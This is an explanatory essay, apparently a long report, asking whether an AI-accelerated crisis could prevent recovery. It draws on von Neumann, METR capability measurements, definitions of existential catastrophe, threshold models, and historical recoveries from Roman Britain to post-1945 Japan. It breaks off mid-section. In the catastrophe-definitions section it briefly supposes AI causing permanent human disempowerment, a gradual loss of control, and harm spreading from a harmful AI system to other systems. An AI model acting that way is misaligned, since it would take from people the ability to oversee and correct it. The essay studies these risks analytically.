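# Could the next technological or economic crisis make recovery impossible?

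## The argument that the next crisis may be different

Humanity has so far survived plagues, world wars, famines and depressions. Some states and cultures vanished, and some regions took generations to regain what they had lost, but no disaster has ended organized life everywhere. This record is a reason to expect recovery from the next crisis, but it may not hold when technology, and artificial intelligence (AI) in particular, changes how fast a disaster unfolds and how far it reaches.

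A shock is an event that damages a system from outside or within, such as a stock-market crash, a cyberattack or a failed technology. A crisis is the period in which a shock threatens functions that a society depends on, such as payments, electricity, food deliveries and public order. The same shock can cause a crisis in one city and a brief disruption in another, and much of the difference comes from resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. Recovery can mean anything from restoring one service to returning a whole society to its earlier rate of growth, so each use of the word needs to specify what is recovering. Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system fails because its parts depend on one another. For example, when one bank defaults, its creditors lose money they had counted on to pay their own debts, so even a bank that made no bad loans can fail.

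### Von Neumann's essay of 1955

The worry that the next crisis may be different is older than AI. In 1955 *Fortune* magazine asked prominent Americans to imagine the next 25 years for a series called "The Fabulous Future: America in 1980". The Free Press recounts that the contributors, who included the Chief Justice and the head of the largest trade-union federation, were mostly cheerful, but John von Neumann was not. His *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) argued that the world was already in a crisis, which would probably develop far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980. Von Neumann was a Hungarian-born mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, a pioneer of game theory and the modern computer, and at the time a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. One of his computers had played a key role in building the hydrogen bomb.

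Von Neumann argued that the industrial revolution could run for a century and a half without wrecking the societies in which it took place because they had room to expand. New industry produced severe tensions, but people could accommodate them because there was always more territory to spread into and a larger political unit to form. He called this room a safety factor and thought it was running out.

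Industry brought cheaper energy, easier control of operations and faster communications, and each made the other two more effective. Von Neumann thought that people mostly used the extra speed to do larger things in the same time, rather than the same things sooner, because human reaction times, habits and other traits of body and mind set the pace of most processes, and machines did not change these traits. Firms, armies and states grew as people did things on a larger scale. For instance, to use an example that is not von Neumann's, a merchant with a telegraph still needed a morning to decide on a purchase, but he could now make it on another continent.

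Growth of that kind has to stop when the units reach the size of the earth, and he believed that they nearly had. The limit appeared first in war. By 1940, he argued, even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small as military units, and only Russia could take a major defeat without collapsing. Nuclear weapons completed the change, since a minor invention in that field might now decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure. Soon, he wrote, existing nations would be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900. This part of the essay is the closest to the present debate because it compares how fast a harm occurs with how fast people can respond.

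He thought it presumptuous to say whether war would come before 1980, but he was bolder about technology. He expected a decade of large-scale industrial effort to make nuclear reactors far more economical, and thought that in a few decades energy might be as free as air. Automatic control would spread through industry, logistics and planning. Within a few decades people would probably also intervene in the weather and climate on a scale then difficult to imagine, which would tie nations' affairs together more thoroughly than the threat of nuclear war had. Energy did not become free and nobody controls the climate, so these forecasts did badly. He did better with a passing remark that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. He had allowed for such errors, writing that most first guesses about how a new technology will affect politics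 turn out wrong.

His recommendations were modest, and he began by ruling out bans on dangerous technologies. Useful and harmful techniques are so closely related that even military secrecy kept them apart for only perhaps five years. A ban would have to be worldwide, because anyone who broke it would gain an advantage, and an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only after nations had settled the disputes that made it necessary. He also could not imagine industrial civilization accepting such restraint unless the disasters had already happened. He observed that even the recent wars had not caused that much disillusion, because the industrial way of life had recovered so well, particularly in the worst-hit areas. His essay therefore treats successful recovery partly as an obstacle to caution.

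Von Neumann thought abolishing war would be a better solution, but doubted that sentiment against it would last, since the revulsion after 1918 had faded within twenty years. He instead saw a need for "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" and new political forms, which he did not describe. These would require patience, flexibility and intelligence. He took some comfort from the past, writing that the species had met similar tests before and seemed to have "a congenital ability to come through, after varying amounts of trouble". This fits poorly with the rest of his essay. If expansion absorbed the earlier troubles and there is nowhere left to expand, having survived them is weaker evidence that the species will survive the next one, a difficulty von Neumann did not resolve.

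### The modern argument in five premises

AI most directly challenges the essay's assumption about human reaction times. Von Neumann could treat them as fixed because people took part in nearly every process that mattered. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out sequences of actions with little human direction. Given a goal, it may read e-mail, search files, write and run code or make a payment, choosing each step based on the last. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete successfully. When agents respond to each other, human reaction times need not set the pace. Technology could then shorten the time a process takes as well as widen the area it affects.

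The modern argument adds this change to von Neumann's finite earth. Its five premises are:

1. Past societies recovered because they had time to respond, regions that the disaster had not harmed, and working fallbacks. A fallback is an older or simpler way of doing a task that still works when the usual one fails, such as cash when card payments stop.
2. Shocks in an economy that relies on AI leave less time to respond.
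3. These shocks reach more places at once, so that fewer unharmed regions remain to send help.
4. Dependence on shared systems removes fallbacks, because people stop maintaining the old way of doing a task once nearly everyone uses the new one.
5. A crisis in which a society has no time, no outside help and no fallback may be permanent.

Each of the three aids in the first premise helps recovery in a different way. Time lets people notice a harm and stop it while it is still small. An unharmed region can supply food, money and skilled workers, and serve as a working example of what is to be rebuilt. A fallback keeps a function going, at lower quality, until the normal system returns. One aid can partly replace another. A town that loses its electricity without warning can manage if the next town sends generators, or if enough houses have wood stoves. The fifth premise therefore concerns a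 crisis in which all three aids are missing. A shock that is fast but local, or global but slow, leaves at least one of them in place.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 could all be true while premise 5 is false. Suppose that a faulty update to software used by most of the world's banks stops card payments on every continent within an hour, at a time when shops no longer accept cash. People would have no time to react, no unaffected region to help them, and no cash to fall back on. But if engineers can withdraw the update, payments would resume within days, though some businesses may have closed for good. A permanent failure would require something more, such as damage that outlasts its cause or the loss of whatever people would use to make repairs.

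The argument also moves from less time, fewer regions and fewer fallbacks in premises 2 to 4 to none in premise 5. A society could lose much of each and still have enough to recover. Premise 1 identifies what helped in the past, which does not rule out recovery by other means, such as surviving knowledge, skills and raw materials.

The claims that crises will be worse, that they will be global, and that they will be permanent are easy to confuse. Less time and fewer fallbacks would make crises worse, and wider reach would make them global, but only the fifth premise concerns permanence. A single attack that could shut hospitals in forty countries would be serious, but that by itself is no reason to think the hospitals would stay shut.

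### How fast AI is changing

The pace of AI progress matters to the argument because laws, supervisors and emergency plans have to fit what AI systems can do when a shock arrives. The available figures measure how well AI systems perform tasks rather than how fast harm spreads, and they are not entirely consistent with one another.

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that METR predicts an AI agent will complete with a given reliability, such as 50%. A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the task is, and the agent may finish it much sooner. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last estimate had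 a wide confidence interval, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks in the set.

METR has since added longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week, doubling every 3.6 months. If that rate lasted, the horizon would grow about tenfold in a year. The trend is clearest where a program can check the answer, as in coding. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, but its researchers scored them and considered none useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

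Figures from inside the companies are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, estimates that the company's agents independently completed 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that part of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

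In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam finds that the tasks AI agents can complete are much shorter when greater reliability is required. At an 80% success rate, agents manage real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of that gap is expected because METR's human testers lacked an employee's background knowledge of each task and so took longer. Naam reports that this might account for as much as a factor of ten, which would still leave a factor of three or four.

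AI models are also unreliable at ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for employees. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that in ShellBench, a test of personal errands such as handling bills and calendars, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect payments in 40.3% of attempts at one task. These failures are only partly reassuring about the risk of a crisis, because an agent that pays the wrong bill is less capable than its makers hoped but may also cause shocks if people give it access to enough accounts.

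It is harder to establish whether progress itself is speeding up. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and very tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in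 October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details could show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but it said it was not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

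## What recovery means and when it is impossible

The fifth premise, that a crisis may be permanent, is too vague to test until someone says what would fail to return. Five things can come back separately:

- basic functions, such as food, water, electricity, payments and public order
- the former level of population or output
- the former growth path, meaning the level that population or output would have reached by now without the crisis
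- the capacity for industry and science, meaning the skills, tools, materials and institutions that let a society make complex goods and discover new things
- people's power to choose their future, which includes the power to reverse a choice that turned out badly

### Four test cases

Suppose bombing destroys half the homes in a city and most of the residents flee. Engineers may restore water and power within months, and builders may replace enough housing for the original population within twenty years. The capacity for industry and science may never be in danger, because the rest of the country still has its universities, steelworks and engineers. However, if an occupying army governs the rebuilt city, its residents have homes and jobs but have not regained any say in how they live.

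An economy can regain its old output without returning to its old trend. Suppose output grows by 2% a year, falls by 10% in a crisis and then grows by 2% a year again. It passes its earlier peak after a little over five years but stays 10% below the path it would otherwise have followed. To rejoin that path, it would have to grow faster than before, such as at 3% a year for almost eleven years. If it never does, the loss is permanent, even though every function works and no knowledge of how to make things has been lost.

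Western Europe after Roman rule is a harder case. In *A Return to Prehistory?*, an extract from his book on the fall of Rome, Ward-Perkins (2005) argues that whole industries and trading networks had disappeared, so the new economy was not a smaller version of the old one. Britain lost the most. Potters there stopped using the wheel in the early fifth century, and it did not return for almost 300 years. The rich could still obtain fine things. The East Anglian ruler buried at Sutton Hoo in the early seventh century had silver from the eastern Mediterranean and superb gold jewellery made in Britain. His wheel-made pottery bottle was almost certainly an expensive import too, though it would have been unremarkable in a Roman peasant's house.

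According to Ward-Perkins, southern Britain regained the economic complexity of the pre-Roman Iron Age only in about 700, when silver coins, coastal trading towns and a large pottery industry at Ipswich appeared. The western Mediterranean kept some of its trade, towns and coinage, but it had started from a much higher level, and parts of Italy also fell below their pre-Roman level.

The decline in skills was probably uneven. The publisher's summary of the historian Robin Fleming's *The Material Fall of Roman Britain, 300-525 CE* includes iron and copper smelting among the skills that largely disappeared. But Ancient Origins, a popular history site, reports on a study in the journal *Antiquity* in which a sediment core from Aldborough, a Roman town in Yorkshire, indicates that metal production continued there after 410 and even grew. Evidence from one town can't show what happened across the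 island, but it suggests that some trades outlived others.

Whether post-Roman Britain recovered depends on the measure. Its basic functions recovered or never wholly failed, since people farmed and kings ruled. Its economic complexity took about three centuries to return even to its pre-Roman level. The former growth path is not a very useful measure here because pre-industrial economies grew so slowly. The capacity for industry did eventually return, and Britain later became the first country to industrialize.

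In the fourth case, a population is healthy, rich and technically advanced but has lost all influence over how its society develops. Figures for output, growth and scientific research would show no sign of a disaster. If the people could never regain that influence, they would have suffered a permanent loss without an economic collapse.

### Which permanent losses are the gravest

In *The precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He divides such catastrophes into three types by the kind of future that people can no longer escape. Extinction leaves a world without humans, and unrecoverable collapse leaves a world without civilization. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilization survives but is locked into a terrible form with little or no value, meaning that the people living under it can no longer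 change it.

In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave examples of both outcomes that people survive. In one, a catastrophe destroys civilization and ruins the environment so badly that the survivors' descendants remain foragers forever. In the other, which he calls a "world in chains", a totalitarian regime gains global power and nobody can ever remove it.

An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines civilizational collapse as a drastic and lasting fall in population or in political, economic or social complexity across essentially the whole world. The end of Roman Britain was too local to meet this definition, and it was not permanent.

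An unrecoverable collapse is mainly a permanent loss of the capacity for industry and science, and an unrecoverable dystopia is a permanent loss of people's power to choose. An economy that stays 10% below its trend forever fits neither description. But Ord's definition of existential catastrophe can cover a world that looks healthy. In a post for Convergence Analysis, a research group, Michael Aird quotes him as saying that an irrevocable end to technological progress would count if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state. A society could then regain everything it has today and still have suffered an existential catastrophe. Whether people accept this depends on how good they think the future could have been, a question that can't be settled by studying past recoveries.

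Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a preprint dated October 8, propose three similar endpoints for disasters in which AI plays a part:

- Human extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive, so even a disaster that killed billions would fall short of it.
- Irreversible civilizational collapse means the permanent loss of the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilization, though people may survive. Recovery does not require rebuilding today's institutions or technologies.
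- Permanent human disempowerment means that humanity loses meaningful influence over the direction of civilization, along with every realistic way to regain it.

The last of these differs from Ord's dystopia because the people who have lost influence may be numerous and comfortable. The paper acknowledges that calling such an outcome existential involves value judgments about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

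They also set out what a complete argument for an AI catastrophe would have to establish. A hazardous process must have real effects, those effects must spread widely, and people must fail to stop them. The result must be a civilization-scale catastrophe, and the survivors must fail to preserve or rebuild enough. They write that each step "requires a separate empirical or theoretical argument". By that standard, evidence that AI agents work faster than people is relevant only to the step at which people fail to stop the harm.

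The probability of a permanent outcome can be divided in the same way:

P(permanent outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent outcome without a catastrophe)

Here Q is the probability that humanity avoids all three endpoints after a catastrophe has happened. The last term covers cases such as a gradual loss of control in which nothing visibly breaks. The paper gives no numbers, but an invented example shows why Q matters. If two people agree that a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, but one puts Q at 95% and the other at 50%, the risk of permanent loss through catastrophe is 0.5% for the first and 5% for the second, a tenfold difference that comes entirely from their views on recovery.

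This conceptual preprint contains no experiments or probability estimates, and it describes its risk scores as uncalibrated. It helps identify which step a piece of evidence supports, but it gives no reason to think any of the steps is likely.

### Impossible, very slow, or too late for those alive

People may say that a society will never recover when they mean only that they will not live to see it. Fleming (2012), in *Recycling in Britain after the Fall of Rome's Metal Economy*, finds that most people in Britain were profoundly poor for the first three or four generations after Roman rule. Recovery came too late for someone born in 420, but later generations achieved it.

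Even a very long period without recovery is weak evidence that a loss is permanent. By 650, Britain had gone more than two centuries without a revival of wheel-made pottery, but an observer who concluded that it was gone for good would have been wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend that anyone who measures a failure to recover by a certain date should report only that recovery had not happened by then. Calling the loss irreversible requires an explanation of why recovery would remain impossible.

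Literal impossibility is too strict a test, because hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. In principle, a quantum fluctuation could restore even an extinct humanity atom by atom. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) raises this problem in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* when she considers defining humanity's potential as the value of the best future that is still possible. Her more realistic example is a global dictatorship that is very likely to last until humans die out but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover, but most people would still regard the takeover as a catastrophe. She concludes that a definition must account for how probable the good and bad futures are, so she favours one based on expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probabilities.

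In the passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, Ord also includes cases in which "some remote chance of recovery" remains, and he deliberately sets no exact limit. In practice, then, calling recovery impossible means that it is very unlikely, for a lasting reason.

The reason has to be lasting because small chances add up. Greaves's 1% is the chance that the dictatorship ever falls. If the chance were 1% in each century, independent of earlier centuries, the chance of it falling within 10,000 years would be about 63%. Such a regime would probably last a very long time but not forever. A permanent one would need some way to keep the chance of overthrow tiny, or shrinking, for as long as humans exist.

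People living through such an event could not be certain whether recovery was still possible. Greaves points out that an observer shortly after a totalitarian takeover could not be sure it was permanent, however likely that seemed. Recovery may also become hopeless before much harm is visible. Ord dates a slow catastrophe, such as one caused by climate change, from the point of no return rather than from the arrival of its worst effects.

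### How a threshold can prevent recovery

One lasting obstacle to recovery is a threshold, a level of damage beyond which a system moves away from its old state instead of back to it. A possible example is the disappearance of wheel-made pottery from Britain. Ward-Perkins suggests, though he finds it hard to believe, that too few buyers remained to support any specialized potters. If he is right, a modest fall in demand would only have made potters poorer, but a larger one would have driven them out of the trade, leaving nobody to train the next generation.

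A simple equation describes this kind of process:

dx/dt = r x (x/A − 1)(1 − x/K)

Here x is a society's working capacity, K is its full level and A is the threshold, which lies between zero and K. The left-hand side is the rate at which x changes, and the positive number r scales that rate. If x is between A and K, both brackets are positive and capacity grows back towards K. If x is below A, the first bracket is negative and capacity shrinks towards zero.

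When K = 1, x = 0.4 means that a shock has left 40% of full capacity. If A = 0.3, the rate of change is r × 0.4 × 0.333 × 0.6, or about 0.08r, and the society recovers. If A = 0.5, the rate is r × 0.4 × (−0.2) × 0.6, or about −0.048r, and the society keeps declining without any further shock. The damage is the same in both cases, so we cannot predict recovery from its size alone.

The equation comes from ecology, where it describes species that do badly when they are scarce, a pattern called the Allee effect. *Rate-induced tipping in a solvable model with the Allee effect* (2026) gives the same equation with r on a different scale. *Allee dynamics* (2017) reports that experiments have found such a threshold in budding yeast. Yeast cells cooperate to break down sucrose, so a sparse population feeds itself poorly and dies out below a certain density.

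The equation also gives the speed at which a society recovers from small shocks. Suppose x is below K by a small amount y. The second bracket is then y/K, and the rest of the right-hand side is close to r K (K/A − 1). Multiplying them gives a growth rate of about r(K/A − 1)y, so the gap shrinks at a proportional rate of about r(K/A − 1). This rate falls to zero as A rises towards K. With K = 1 and r equal to 1 per year, half of a small loss disappears in under four months if A = 0.3, in about eight months if A = 0.5 and in about six years if A = 0.9. With A = 0.9, the society also cannot recover from a loss of more than a tenth of its capacity.

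Slow recovery may therefore be a warning. *Measuring complexity* (2019) describes an experiment in which Veraart and her colleagues exposed cyanobacteria, which are photosynthetic microbes, to increasingly strong light. The population took increasingly long to recover from disturbances and collapsed once the light passed a certain level. But not every system slows down before it collapses, so a series of quick recoveries doesn't prove that a system is safe. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (2019) presents a model of a species whose reproduction depends on its population density. As its territory shrinks, its density rises and it recovers faster from small losses, even though it is closer to extinction.

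### When undoing the cause does not undo the damage

Conditions can also change too fast for a system to keep up, even if it could have withstood the same change at a slower pace. Suppose x is climbing back from 0.4, with r equal to 1 per year, while A rises from 0.3 to 0.5. If A takes ten years to rise, x passes 0.5 within about a year and continues to full capacity. If A rises overnight, x is below the threshold and falls to zero. Mathematicians call this rate-induced tipping.

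*A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction* (2026) separates the effect of speed from the effect of a threshold. It starts with a predator-prey model in which the prey population can crash when conditions change too fast and later resurge. When the model also includes a threshold below which the prey cannot sustain themselves, the same kind of crash can end in extinction. This is close to the difference between the modern argument's second premise, about speed, and its fifth, about permanence.

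Undoing the cause of a crisis may not undo the damage, because a system's state can depend on its history as well as on present conditions. This dependence is called hysteresis. For example, a shock might leave x at 0.4 and also raise A from 0.3 to 0.5, perhaps by closing suppliers that other firms rely on. Capacity then begins to fall because x is below A. If people reopen the suppliers and bring A back to 0.3 while x is still 0.35, the society recovers. If they do this only after x has fallen to 0.25, capacity keeps declining even though A has returned to its value before the crisis.

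Which of these outcomes occurs depends on the response delay, the time from the start of a harm to effective action against it. In this example, x takes about 1.5/r to fall from 0.4 to 0.3, so people have about eighteen months to reverse the cause if r is 1 per year, and about eight weeks if r is 10 per year. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that shutting down a harmful AI system may prevent further damage but does not remove what has already spread to other systems.

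This model is an illustration, and there is no agreed way to measure x or A for a whole society. The equation also leaves out much of what people do after a disaster. Outside help could raise x from 0.25 to 0.35, which is enough for recovery to continue unaided if A = 0.3. Survivors could also lower A through deliberate rebuilding, for instance by switching to simpler tools that need fewer specialists and customers. A single number also doesn't show that a country may lose its banks and keep its farms.

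Above all, the equation assumes that a collapse to zero is permanent, so it cannot be evidence that a real collapse would be. British pottery is a counterexample to that assumption, because wheel-throwing disappeared from the island and later returned. The bottle at Sutton Hoo shows that potters abroad had kept the skill in the meantime, but after a worldwide collapse there might be nowhere left to relearn it from.

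## How past societies recovered from disasters

The modern argument's first premise is that time, unharmed regions and fallbacks made past recoveries possible. Historians have mostly studied famous collapses one at a time, which makes it hard to tell what was usual. Researchers have now compiled larger samples, in which recovery was common but often took generations, and the society that emerged could be very different from the old one.

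### Population downturns over 30,000 years

The longest record comes from radiocarbon dating. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) compares 154 population downturns in 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics, over 30,000 years. Because there are no headcounts for most of that period, the study estimates population from dated remains at archaeological sites, on the assumption that more people light more fires and eat more meals, and so leave more charcoal and bone to date.

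Each radiocarbon date is a range of possible years, some more probable than others. Researchers add up these probabilities for all the samples in a region, and the total rises and falls with human activity. They pool similar dates from the same site so that one heavily excavated village does not dominate the result.

To find downturns, Riris and colleagues fitted an exponential growth curve to each region's dates. They then simulated 1,000 sets of dates from that curve to see how far the total would stray from it by chance. They counted a period as a downturn if the real total fell below the 90% range of the simulations. They left out downturns of ten years or less, which could be artefacts of the method.

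The 154 downturns lasted a median of 98 years. About 30% lasted 50 years or less, while 29 lasted more than five centuries. Activity fell by more than half in about a third of the 154 downturns. A town that burned down and rebuilt within a few years would not appear in these figures, so they are of little use for judging how quickly people can recover from smaller disasters.

Most regions had not regained their old level when the downturn ended. In 86% of cases activity was still lower than at the start, although 40% had regained at least 90% of it. A new downturn often began before the region had made up the last one. The study scores recovery with a formula:

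R = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

Here b is activity at the start of the downturn, x is its lowest level and e is its level at the end. When activity falls from 100 to 60, R is 0 if it stays there, 0.6 if it climbs back to 90 and 1 if it returns to 100. The median R was 0.64. A region with that score, if still below its starting level, had regained about 78% of the activity it lost.

The formula ignores whether e is above or below b, so growing well past the old level counts as poor recovery. A region that ends at 110 also scores 0.6, and one that ends at 150 scores about −0.1. Eleven downturns in central China, Korea and the Caribbean had negative scores for this reason, even though, according to the paper, populations there recovered faster than the norm.

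Riris and colleagues found that populations with more frequent downturns lost less in each one and recovered better. Frequency accounts for about 46% of the variation in how well populations withstood a downturn and 29% in how well they recovered. Farmers and herders had more downturns than people who lived by marine foraging or a mixture of methods. The researchers speculate that survivors learned more about their land, strengthened their ties with neighbouring groups and passed on the practices that had worked.

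This finding depends on an unusual measure of frequency. The study divides each downturn's place in its region's sequence by that downturn's own length. A region's fifth downturn therefore scores 100 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years and 10 if it lasted 500, however long the gaps between downturns were. Short downturns may do less damage because they end sooner, which would produce some of the same correlation even if populations learned nothing.

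Dated remains also show only how many people were active in a place, not whether they ate well, who ruled them or whether they descended from the earlier inhabitants.

### Pueblo societies before their transformations

Tree rings provide a much finer record. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) covers maize farmers in what is now the southwestern United States between about AD 500 and 1300. The outermost ring of a roof beam shows the year the tree was cut, so the number of beams from each year indicates how much people were building.

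Building went through several booms, each with its own architecture, pottery and pattern of settlement. The booms ended in slumps, when communities broke up and people changed how and where they lived. The study counts five such transformations. After the earlier ones, people started building again but did not return to their former way of life.

The researchers looked for slowing recovery from small disturbances, which may warn that a society is nearing a threshold. If a society takes longer to recover from a bad harvest, the amount of building each year will be more similar to the year before, and the swings around the trend will grow larger. The researchers measured both effects in a moving window, 60 years long for the earlier periods and 20 for the last two. The similarity between successive years rose before four of the five transformations. The researchers estimate that chance would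 produce such a pattern about 0.4% of the time.

Drought alone does not explain the pattern, since years that were as bad or worse for maize occurred in the middle of periods without ending them. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that villages outgrew their nearby fields, differences in wealth widened and violence spread, until people lost faith in the established order. Other archaeological evidence shows violence rising towards the end of three periods. But tree-felling is an indirect measure of what people thought of their society, and Scheffer and colleagues call their reconstruction partly speculative.

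The last and most dramatic transformation showed no warning sign. Building fell abruptly in 1217 and later revived as conditions for maize improved. It then collapsed from the 1270s, during a severe climatic downturn. The entire remaining farming population left the Four Corners region and survived because it could move to places to the south and southeast. Scheffer and colleagues attribute the transformation to outside causes, including climate and pressure from other groups, but the test could have missed a signal because the final period was so short. Even a society with no visible loss of resilience may face a shock too large for it to withstand.

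### Why similar disasters had different outcomes

The same kind of disaster can ruin one state but not another. In *Navigating polycrisis*, Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues (2023) examine why, using CrisisDB, a database of more than 150 past crises. They argue that drought, cold and disease do the most harm where three pressures have already built up: falling living standards for most people, growing competition among elites for a limited number of positions, and a state that is losing money and authority. People in such a society find it harder to organize a common response.

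The Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644 to 1911, coped with ecological shocks much better in the eighteenth century than in the nineteenth. In the eighteenth century, officials used state granaries to feed people after these shocks, and there was little serious turmoil. By the nineteenth century, the population had outgrown the available farmland, many ambitious men had failed to win government posts through the examinations, and corruption and neglect had weakened the granaries. Similar ecological stresses now came with a sharp rise in internal war. The leader of the Taiping rebellion of 1850 to 1864, one of the bloodiest civil wars in history, had repeatedly failed the examinations.

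The Ottoman Empire survived the worst drought in its history, which struck in the 1590s during a period of rebellion and foreign war. Parts of the empire lost half their population or more between the 1580s and the 1630s, but the state recovered. It maintained its irrigation and water systems, continued to distribute food and suppressed the rebellions. Hoyer and colleagues point out that the deaths and displacement also relieved some of the pressure on resources.

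The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the theory, so the cases do not test it. The team's later work makes outcomes look harder to predict. *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (2025), by some of its members, compares 168 crises and finds no typical one. Consequences such as war, epidemics and reform were uncorrelated with one another. The paper's preprint (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2024) reports that a society's territory, religion, administrative size and place in history also did little to predict these consequences. *The Spectrum of (Poly)Crisis*, another preprint from the project, places crises on a spectrum, with today's at one extreme.

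*What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (FJehn, 2024), a summary of a 2024 preprint, gives a median crisis length of 22 years. This is much shorter than the median population downturn because the database records periods of social and political stress, while a population may take generations to regrow. About half of the crises led to civil war, but only about 5% ended in some form of collapse.

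Severe crises were no more likely than mild ones to produce reforms that increased people's welfare or freedom. Such reforms followed 65% of crises that included a revolution and 23% of those that did not, although this does not show that the revolutions caused the reforms.

A few states reformed in time to avoid widespread violence. The Complexity Science Hub's *When Collapse Wasn't Inevitable* describes a study of four: the early Roman Republic, England during the Chartist movement (a nineteenth-century campaign for the vote), Russia under Alexander II, and the United States in the Progressive Era. Enough of the elite accepted reforms that reduced their wealth or privilege, and the state was able to carry them out.

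All four states had also expanded their territory in the decades before, which gave them more resources to distribute, and Rome and England could send part of their populations abroad. This room to expand is close to what von Neumann called a safety factor, and much of it came from taking other people's land. Four cases is also a very small sample, and Jehn (2025) warns in *Reform or ruin* that they may be cherry-picked. He counts Russia as only a partial success, because elite resistance weakened the reforms and revolution came in 1917.

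### The Black Death

The Black Death, a plague pandemic, reached the ports of southern Europe in 1347 and had spread across most of the continent by 1351. Estimates of its death toll range from about a third to 60% of Europeans. The higher figure comes from the historian Ole Benedictow's *The Black Death, 1346–1353* (2004) and implies about 50 million deaths in a population of 80 million.

England's records let historians trace its recovery from the Black Death. In *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015), Stephen Broadberry and colleagues estimate that the population fell from 4.8 million in 1348 to 2.6 million in 1351. Plague kept returning, and by 1450 the population was only about 1.9 million. It did not pass its 1348 level until the first half of the seventeenth century, 250 to 300 years after the plague arrived.

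The main institutions recovered far sooner, or never stopped working. The crown kept collecting taxes, and in 1349, while people were still dying, it issued an ordinance to hold wages at their old level. Parliament strengthened it with a statute in 1351. Wages rose anyway over the following century because workers had become scarce and land plentiful. Serfdom, which had tied many peasants to their lords' estates, had largely disappeared from England by about 1500.

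Many ordinary people were better off in 1450 than their ancestors had been in 1348, even though the population was less than half as large. A graph of population, such as one based on radiocarbon dates, would show a century of decline but not this improvement. The improvement does not make the plague a benefit, because the people it killed had no share in the gains.

The Black Death also struck Egypt, but with a different result. According to FJehn, Egypt's elites responded mainly with repression and did not redistribute wealth. The historian Stuart Borsch also emphasizes irrigation in *The Black Death in Egypt and England* (2005). Egyptian farming relied on dikes and canals that needed constant work, and the system decayed when there were too few peasants to maintain it and landlords failed to organize repairs. England's fields depended on rain, so half as many farmers could still work the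 best half of the land. Egypt, unlike England, may thus have had a minimum workforce below which farming became less productive for the survivors too.

### Bombed cities after 1945

Unlike the plague, bombing in the Second World War destroyed buildings and machines but left most people alive. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein studied its effects on Japan in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002). American aircraft attacked 66 cities and destroyed almost half of their buildings. Some cities lost up to half their population, counting both refugees and the dead.

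Davis and Weinstein compared 114 cities, some heavily bombed and others barely touched, to see whether those that shrank most relative to the others between 1940 and 1947 then grew fastest up to 1960. To separate the bombing from other causes of decline, they used only the part of the wartime change that deaths and destroyed buildings could predict. The estimated coefficient was close to −1, which means that a typical city made up roughly its whole relative loss by 1960. A coefficient of 0 would have meant that it made up none.

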